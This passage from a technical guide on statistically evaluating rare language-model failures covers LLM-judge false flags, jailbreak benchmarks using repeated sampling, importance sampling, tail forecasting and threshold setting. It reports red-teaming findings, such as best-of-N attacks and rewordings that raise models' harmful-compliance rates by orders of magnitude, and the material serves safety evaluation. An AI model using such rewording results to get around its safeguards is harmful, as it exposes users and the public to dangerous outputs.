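With $f$ at 1%, a prompt that never fails has a 10% chance of at least one flag in ten responses, 39% in 50 and 63% in 100. The chance is also nearly the same for safe and slightly unsafe prompts. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 responses and the judge catches 90% of failures, the chance of at least one flag in 100 responses is 67%, compared with 63% for a prompt that never fails.

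Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8. They counted a request as successful if at least one response passed. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a Qwen3 judge with a detailed rubric 50%. One researcher who read the responses informally put the rate at about 42%. With a single response per request, all three automated methods gave 0%. Repeated sampling appeared to expose real failures, but the choice of judge could double the measured success rate.

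The number of responses matters as much as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack needed only one success among 392 responses to each request, while the second had a single response per request. If 1% of the responses to a request are failures, the chance of at least one failure in 392 responses is 98%.

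Requiring several flags reduces false alarms. With 100 responses and a 1% false-flag rate, a prompt that never fails has a 26% chance of at least two flags, 8% of at least three and 2% of at least four. Requiring more flags also lowers sensitivity. A prompt that fails 2% of the time would reach four flags only about 30% of the time. If the evaluator tests 1,000 prompts that never fail, about 18 will still reach four flags by chance.

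The evaluator also has to allow for uncertainty in the false flag rate. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) addresses the same problem in privacy tests that try to identify records used to train a model. If a test wrongly flags one of 1,000 records that weren't in the training data, it must flag at least seven of 1,000 training records for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The same threshold would apply to 1,000 sampled responses if the judge had flagged one of 1,000 responses known to be acceptable.

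All these calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is often false for responses to the same prompt. For example, a judge might flag every response that mentions a certain drug, even if the advice is safe. In the extreme case, a false flag rate of 1% could mean that the judge flags every response to 1% of safe prompts and no responses to the rest. Only 1% of safe prompts would then have at least one flag, instead of 63%. But each of those prompts would have 100 flags, so requiring four flags, or even 50, would not remove them.

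Several flags are therefore stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the judge's errors vary between responses. The Schwinn audit found that a single flag from a best-of-N attack gave little confidence that the model had failed. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that false flags often affected its repeated-sampling results less than its single-response results, because most successful attacks produced several flagged responses. This supports repeated sampling when attacks succeed often, but not for prompts where only one or two responses in 100 are flagged.

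Having people read the flagged responses removes the need to assume independence. One confirmed failure proves that the prompt can fail, even if every other flag is false. If none of the flagged responses is a real failure, the evaluator should also have people read some unflagged ones.

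## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a small sample

By the 3/N rule in the previous section, an evaluator who sees no failures in 100 responses can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A company that answers a million requests a day has to worry about failures thousands of times rarer. Ordinary sampling can find these failures in principle, but it soon requires too many responses to be practical, so researchers have adapted methods that engineers and financial analysts use for rare events.

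### How many responses a rare failure takes

The 3/N rule also implies that an evaluator needs about $3/p$ independent responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability $p$ at least once. A 1-in-10,000 failure requires about 30,000 responses, which would cost about $1,470 for a single prompt at the earlier example's price of 4.9 cents per response, including its judgment. A one-in-a-million failure requires about three million responses, or about $147,000.

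Measuring a failure's rate takes more responses than seeing the failure once. The relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, that takes about a million responses.

Failures too rare to appear in a small sample still happen after release. If a model answers a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, it will fail once a day on average. At least one failure will occur on 63% of days and in 99.9% of weeks.

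### What 10,000 responses per request revealed

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for rare failures by brute-force sampling. The table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests described earlier with at least one flagged response, meaning one that the judge, StrongREJECT, scored 0.75 or higher. The last column, calculated from those shares, gives the rate of false flags that would produce the 10,000-response figure even if the model never failed.

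| Model | One response | 10,000 responses | False-flag rate that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The single response always used the most probable token, while the 10,000 were sampled at a temperature of 1, so some of the increase may come from the difference in temperature. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 acceptable responses 63% of the time, which is almost exactly Qwen's figure.

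Angell and colleagues report no human check of the flagged responses, though they print a few examples and acknowledge that judges make mistakes. One example, which scored exactly 0.75, contains a warning that forging identity documents is illegal, followed by "general steps". A judge and a person might disagree about whether those steps would help anyone. In the Schwinn audit, most of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, but many of them came from attacks, so that share doesn't directly apply here.

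The lower figures for other models suggest that false flags explain only part of the result. The same judge checked Olmo's responses and flagged a response to only 17.9% of requests. If false flags are spread evenly over responses, the judge's false-flag rate on Olmo is at most about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false flags alone would mark at most 17.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's requests, and genuine failures would still have to occur on about 68% of its requests to explain the total of 74.0%. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, but the Schwinn audit found that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the response.

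In a smaller test in the same paper, with 100 responses to each of 100 requests, 11% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B had at least one flag. If false flags were spread evenly at a rate of 1 in 7,400, only 1.3% of requests would have one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the observed share was 17%, compared with an expected 1.0%. The flags are therefore concentrated on certain requests. This could happen because the model is riskier on some requests than others, or because the judge consistently misclassifies responses on certain topics.

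People could have settled much of this by reading a few flagged responses for each of the roughly 230 requests to Llama 3.1 8B that had any. Without that check, 74.0% is only the share of requests with a flagged response. The share with a harmful response is unknown, and it could be higher than 74.0% because the judge may also miss failures.

### Reweighting responses from a version that fails more often

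When failures are rare, direct sampling yields almost only acceptable responses. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each response to correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain response, that response gets a weight of 1/1,000.

For a prompt $c$ and $k$ responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered version, the estimated failure rate is

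$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid c)$ is the probability that the original model gives the response, $q(x_i \mid c)$ is the probability that the altered version gives it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the response's weight. The software computes both probabilities by multiplying the response's token probabilities.

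For example, suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered version fails half the time. In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 responses from the altered version are failures, the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001$, the original model's true failure rate. Its relative standard error would be 4.5%. Sampling the original model directly would take five million responses to match that.

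The reduction in responses is much smaller in practice. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling, and could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. One reason is that real weights vary widely, so a few responses can dominate the sum. Another is that the team compared its estimates with 10,000 direct responses per request, too few to demonstrate a much larger reduction.

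The method also worked on ordinary prompts. The team tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 20 leading questions that might draw out flattery and 20 that might draw out made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

An evaluator needs the model's weights to use this method, which rules out most tests of commercial models by outsiders. Angell and colleagues also tested only single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering. Longer conversations require a simulated user, and for a reasoning model the probability has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

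### How a reweighted estimate can go wrong

The formula is unbiased as long as the altered version can produce every failure the original can. Its estimates are then right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off.

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other with a probability of 9 in 100,000. The altered version produces the first kind in half of its responses but the second in only 1 in 100,000. In 99.5% of tests with 500 responses, the second kind doesn't appear, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.5%, the second kind appears once, with a weight of 9, and raises the estimate to about 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but an evaluator who repeats the test ten times will probably get ten similar estimates, all about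 ten times too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and explains why language models are prone to it. A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Pushing the altered version harder towards failure can also make it repeat the few kinds of failure that are easiest to find.

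The accuracy of very low estimates is hard to check. Ten flags in 10,000 direct responses give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. When the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, direct samples of this size usually contain no flags, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no flags from their comparison. The paper still reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. In such cases, failure may be extremely unlikely, or the altered version may never have produced the relevant kind of failure.

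Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing more than 300 events whose probabilities they could determine independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. Some were as rare as one in a billion. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered version. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar models. The two models tested were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and a program could recognize the events without error.

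Identifying harmful responses requires a judge, and importance sampling does not correct the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses. To show that the true failure rate is one in a million, an evaluator would need to know that the judge's false-flag rate is even lower. By the 3/N rule, confirming this would require the judge to check about three million responses labelled acceptable without flagging any. An evaluator can instead have people read the flagged responses with the largest weights, since those determine most of the estimate.

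Other methods are designed to avoid extreme weights. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often less safe variants of a model comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. They took requests that Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 attempts and tested whether the method could separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never did. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it outperformed their own implementation of importance sampling. But the test measured only how well the method ranked requests, on one model, and the trend is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

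In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a numerical score to steer sampling towards unusual responses. Their experiments measured the readability of children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it never produced an event with a verified probability below about 1 in 100,000.

### The same request in other words

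Because the estimates took less compute, it was practical to test many wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of 309 of the requests, without asking it to get around the models' refusals. They then used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate for each wording. Rewording changed many of the rates by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes.

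| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000013% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will usually exaggerate the effect, so the team also sampled directly. For each of 100 requests, it drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one flagged response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. Noisy estimates can't explain a difference this large. However, the same judge scored both stages, so the selection may have favored wordings whose responses the judge tends to misread.

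Some of the rewordings also changed what the user was asking for. In one printed example, the original user wants to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. In the rewording, the user admits being at fault and asks for help to proceed legally. A model has more reason to help with the second request.

Even so, a very low failure rate for one wording is weak evidence about the risk from a request that people will phrase in many ways. Suppose users are equally likely to choose the original wording or any of the 25 rewordings, and Llama fails 28% of the time on one rewording but almost never on the other wordings. The overall failure rate is then $0.28/26$, or about 1.1%, roughly 80,000 times the rate for the original wording. An evaluator who can sample only 2,600 responses would learn more from 100 responses to each of the 26 wordings than from 2,600 to one.

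### Forecasting the riskiest prompt among many

An evaluator can test only a small share of the prompts that users will send, so the riskiest prompt after release will probably be worse than any in the test. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one in 1,000 tested prompts has a failure rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will too. Angell and colleagues tested this formula by using 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast the riskiest of the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was fairly easy, since a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't forecast a failure rate higher than that of the riskiest tested prompt. If no tested prompt has a failure rate above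 $\tau$, then $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast probability is zero for any number of new prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Statisticians call this a Gumbel-type tail. The method fits that line to the riskiest tested prompts and extends it:

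1. Estimate the failure rate $p$ for each tested prompt, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Higher scores mean higher risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of tested prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. For $n$ future prompts, set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper's final formula has a sign error.)
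5. Convert the score back into a failure rate, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

Because of the double logarithm, if a failure rate is $10^{-r}$, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $r$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts start at a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and to 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000. These exponents correspond to failure rates of 0.2% and 1.7%.

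Small errors in the data become larger errors in the forecast. If the second measured rate were $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used up to 1,000 of the prompts to make forecasts about much larger sets, mostly for Claude models from 2024. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses the average and standard deviation of all the scores instead of just the ten highest. The table gives the average error as a power of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

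| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme value method did better every time, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. It underestimated that prompt's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. How often a method underestimates risk may matter more for a safety decision than its average error.

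The third row of the table matters because a large set of prompts can be dangerous even if no single prompt is. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searched them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error for the riskiest prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But the lowest nonzero failure rate that 100 responses can show is 1%, so the possible errors were much smaller than in the other tests. The method also can't use a prompt with no observed failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Evaluators who have the model's weights could use importance sampling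 to estimate failure rates for those prompts.

The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. People who want a harmful response will change prompts that fail, and the rewording results show how much a small change can matter. The team expects the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this, and the team never extrapolated to more than 1,000 times as many prompts as it had tested.

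The straight line is also an assumption. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested how reliably the shape of a tail can be measured, using toxicity scores for four models' responses. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 tail points per condition, adding noise to one model's input appeared to make its tail much heavier, and a standard test of fit detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was one thirtieth as large.

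Zhou also found that limiting scores to a range of 0 to 1 can make a tail look heavy when it isn't, because the worst responses pile up near 1. After a transformation that removed the limits, all four tails were close to the Gumbel type. This gives some support to the method of Jones and colleagues, who also transform their probabilities and fit only a line rather than estimating the tail's shape. Ten points are very few, though, so an evaluator should repeat the fit with different random subsets of the tested prompts. A forecast that changes by a factor of 100 between subsets can't support a decision that depends on a factor of ten.

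### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

An evaluator can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages instead of extrapolating to it. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might consist of four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has occurred. Each step is common enough to measure with a few hundred or a thousand samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this idea to prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. Their method, RareTrap, needs a numerical measure of severity, such as the length of the response. If $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

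$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1})$$

The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of the responses.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe 10% pass, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts. Accept a change only if the new response still passes the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
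4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity. Multiply that share by 0.1 for every threshold passed on the way.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target. The estimated probability is therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. The test took 3,700 responses, and sampling that many directly would have produced only about one that reached the target.

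Because the method needs only prompts and responses, outsiders can use it on commercial models. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 responses, across ten open models and two commercial ones. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. The team makes no claim about how accurate the method is for much rarer events.

Length suits this method because it increases gradually, so a 2,000-token response is partway to a 20,000-token one. Harm often has no such intermediate values. If a judge gives every refusal a 0, the evaluator can't tell which refusals were closest to compliance and has no basis for choosing the 100 prompts to keep. Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias the estimate even when severity is measured in tokens or repetition. Random sampling may also cause the procedure to keep a prompt because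 of one unusually long response that the prompt would rarely produce again. This applies to the commercial models, which sampled at their default settings, but not to the open models, which always chose the most probable token.

The biggest limitation is that the probabilities apply to prompts unlike those people write. Eshra and colleagues needed a distribution that they could sample from and modify, so they turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second language model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to each of the 200 prompts it received.

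Changing the second model changes the distribution, and therefore the estimates. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. The paper therefore describes its results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer could use them to compare models on the same artificial prompts, or to check whether a fix made a behavior rarer. A developer could not predict the number of failures in a product by multiplying these estimates by the number of requests it receives. That prediction requires prompts that resemble real use, as in deployment simulation.

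## Testing the signal and setting a threshold for action

A failure rate describes a prompt or a set of prompts, but a product has to show each response, withhold it, look up more information or send it to a person. That choice usually depends on a signal that needs no human label, such as semantic entropy or the spread of a judge's scores. The evaluator should first check that the signal predicts failures on the task at hand, because a signal that works well on one task can be useless on another.

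### Checking the signal against labelled responses

The check needs prompts from the real task that played no part in choosing or tuning the signal:

1. Draw k responses to each prompt and compute the signal.
2. Have people label the response that a user would have received as a failure or a success.
3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Sort the prompts by the signal. For each possible threshold, compute the share of responses at or below it and the error rate among them.

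*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the share of accepted responses "coverage" and the error rate among them "selective risk". Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means a better signal. The table shows four points on such a curve for an invented set of 1,000 labelled responses, 100 of which are failures.

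| Accept if semantic entropy is | Share accepted | Failures accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 4% |
| At most 0.4 | 70% | 42 | 6% |
| At most 0.6 | 80% | 56 | 7% |
| Anything | 100% | 100 | 10% |

The AUROC computed from these four groups is 0.70. An uninformative signal would leave the error rate at about 10% in every row. With this signal, the evaluator can reduce the error rate to 4% by withholding half of the responses, but can't reduce it further. The remaining 20 failures have the same entropy as 480 successes because the model repeated the same error in every sample.

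Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a floor on the error rate in real data. Semantic entropy had respectable AUROCs on TriviaQA, from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B. But on BioASQ, a biomedical question set, no threshold on an entropy-based signal brought Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything. When they tuned the threshold for a strict target error rate, the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

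The team lowered the floor by adding a second signal, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to predict whether an answer would be correct. Combining its output with the entropy usually improved the risk–coverage curve and brought actual error rates closer to their targets, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The classifier requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

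The AUROC is also a poor guide to the share of flags that will be false when failures are rare. Suppose a signal flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes. If 1% of responses are failures, only about 7% of flagged responses will be failures. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) therefore prefers the area under the precision–recall curve for unbalanced data. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

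The number of labelled failures limits how precisely the check can measure the signal's quality. With 20 failures and 180 successes, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the signal could be nearly useless or quite good. With 100 failures and 900 successes, the margin is about 0.06.

### How the choice of labels changes the ranking

Many published comparisons of uncertainty signals use an automatic measure of correctness instead of human labels. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed that these measures often disagree, and that a researcher can make a method look better by choosing a measure that favours it.

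One simple cause is the length of the reference answers. ROUGE-2 and BLEU score an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference answer. A widely used implementation gives a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either text has fewer than two words, and a BLEU score of zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the question sets have only one or two words, so many correct answers count as wrong.

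The next table shows how often each method ranked among the top three on the question sets. The middle column uses the average over several judge models, and the last column uses whichever correctness measure favoured the method most.

| Method | Averaged judges | Most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
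| Probability of the most likely response | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Even the length of the answer, which the team included as a crude baseline, could reach the top three more than half the time.

Random labelling errors do less damage to a ranking than systematic ones. If each label is wrong with probability $p$, independently of everything else, the measured AUROC becomes

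$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

If half of the responses are failures and 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If only 5% of responses are failures and 5% of labels are wrong, it falls to about 0.65, because about half of the labelled failures are really successes. Random errors move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the methods keep their order in a large enough sample. Systematic errors can change that order. For example, if a judge tends to mark long answers as wrong, any signal that rises with length will appear to predict failure.

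Ielanskyi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- **Average over judges.** Compute the AUROC separately with each of several judge models and prompts, then take the mean. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and going past about ten brought little more.
- **Use tasks with exact checks.** A program can run tests on generated code, or check whether a text meets formal constraints such as a required word count.
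- **Test on inputs that should cause uncertainty.** These include unanswerable questions and passages with shuffled words.
- **Combine results with Elo ratings.** As in chess, each comparison between two methods on one dataset and model counts as a game. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one.

Averaging over judges doesn't remove errors that they share, and Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Shared errors can arise in the constrained writing task, where comparing a response with a reference text is misleading because two texts can both satisfy the constraints and have nothing else in common. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the exact check. Open-ended advice has the same problem and no exact check, so human labels are the best option.

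The shuffled passages are weaker evidence, because a signal that reacts to damaged input could still miss ordinary mistakes. The methods also ranked noticeably differently on this test than on the others. No method was best on every test, and simple methods often did as well as complicated ones.

### What to do with a risky response, and at what cost

Suppose the evaluator can estimate the probability $p$ that a response is a failure. If a person checks it, the company pays for the review whether or not anything is wrong. If nobody checks it, the company pays for a miss with probability $p$. Review is therefore cheaper when

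$$p > \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, and states it as a minimum confidence of $1 - c_{\text{review}}/c_{\text{miss}}$. The paper applies it to agents, which implicitly choose between acting and escalating whenever they act without asking. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), sending a support ticket to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a person sort it, so the model should route a ticket itself only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

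The formula changes if the system withholds the response without review, because withholding then has a cost only when the response was acceptable. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the threshold as $c_{\text{FA}}/(c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{FA}})$, where $c_{\text{FA}}$ is the cost of such a false alarm. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs $25, the system should withhold responses with a failure probability above 20%.

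A lookup, such as a web search, is worth trying when it takes fewer resources than a review and could supply a fact the model lacks. It won't help with a story or a question of taste. After a lookup, the system should compute the signal again, because the lookup may not have helped.

The evaluator can't put an entropy of 0.9 directly into these formulas because it isn't a probability of failure. They can either use labelled data to fit a curve that converts the signal into a failure rate, or add up the costs at each threshold and pick the cheapest. Suppose a labelled set has 1,000 responses and 50 failures, a miss costs $100, and reviewers catch every failure they see. One threshold sends 100 responses to review, including 30 failures, and a lower one sends 300, including 45 failures.

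| Review cost | No review | Review 100 | Review 300 | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| $10 each | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $10,000 |

Doubling the price of a review changes the best threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates this price as the reviewers' total time multiplied by their hourly pay. The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate when the harm is an injury, so it is worth checking whether the best threshold stays the same across a plausible range of costs. The evaluator should then measure the chosen threshold's cost once on fresh data, because the cheapest of several thresholds compared on one dataset tends to look cheaper than it is.

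### Guaranteeing an error rate among accepted responses

When nobody can agree on what a miss costs, a company may prefer to set a limit, such as at most 5% failures among the responses it shows. Choosing a threshold whose observed error rate is 5% won't ensure this, since the rate on new responses could easily be higher. The solution is to leave a margin, using the exact interval from the section on failure rates:

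1. Fix the target error rate, the confidence level and a short list of thresholds.
2. Label a calibration set, with one response per prompt so that the responses are independent.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted responses and the errors among them.
4. Compute the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate.
5. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target.

For example, 4 errors in 200 accepted responses is an error rate of 2%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.5%. That bound meets a target of 5% but not 4%. The table also shows a stricter and a looser threshold.

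| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| Middle | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Loose | 300 | 9 | 3% | 5.2% |

The strict threshold has the lowest observed error rate but a higher bound than the middle one, because it accepts fewer responses. Even with no errors, the evaluator needs at least 59 accepted responses to meet a 5% target, and 299 to meet a 1% target.

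Trying several thresholds weakens the guarantee. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with three thresholds the chance that at least one is too low can approach 15%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three, the middle threshold's bound rises from 4.5% to 5.3% and the strict threshold's rises to 5.9%, so no threshold meets the target. With twice as many labels and the same observed rates, the middle threshold's bound would be about 4.1%, which would meet the target.

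The evaluator can avoid the correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stopping at the first that fails. The evaluator can accept a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the table, the strict and middle thresholds pass and the loose one fails, so the evaluator keeps the middle one. A third option is to choose a threshold using half of the labels and compute a single bound using the other half.

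The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. If a judge labelled the calibration set, the bound limits how often that judge would mark accepted responses as failures, and the true failure rate may be higher.

### Limiting the average harm over all prompts

Conformal risk control is a related method that can use graded severity. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, applied it to sampled answers. The loss $L_i$ for a response is its severity, from 0 to 1, if the system would show it, and 0 if the system would withhold it. With $n$ calibration responses, the basic method picks the loosest threshold $\lambda$ for which

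$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next response. With 199 calibration responses and a budget $\alpha$ of 0.05, the losses can total at most 9. The expected loss on a new response is then at most 0.05 if it comes from the same source as the calibration responses.

This average counts every withheld response as zero loss. A system that shows only 10% of its responses can therefore meet the budget with an average loss of 0.05, even though half the answers users see are completely wrong. Conformal risk control suits a company that wants to limit total harm, while the upper bound in the previous section is better for users who need to trust the answers they see. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold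 whose average loss exceeds the budget.

Pang and colleagues divide the calibration data into batches and resample within them, which requires fewer calls to the model. The correction is then $1/(G+1)$, where $G$ is the number of batches. With fewer than 99 batches, the method cannot meet a budget of 0.01, however good the answers are.

They tested two signals, a judge's score and what they call Gram energy, on four sets of factual questions. Gram energy measures how closely a response's embedding matches those of the other samples. If four of five responses are identical and the fifth is unrelated, each of the four gets $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$ and the fifth gets $\sqrt{1/5} \approx 0.45$. The table gives how much less severe the errors were in the answers shown than in those withheld.

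| Signal and threshold | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, fixed threshold | 12.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| Judge's score, calibrated | 98.9% | 78.3% | 65.3% | 46.5% |
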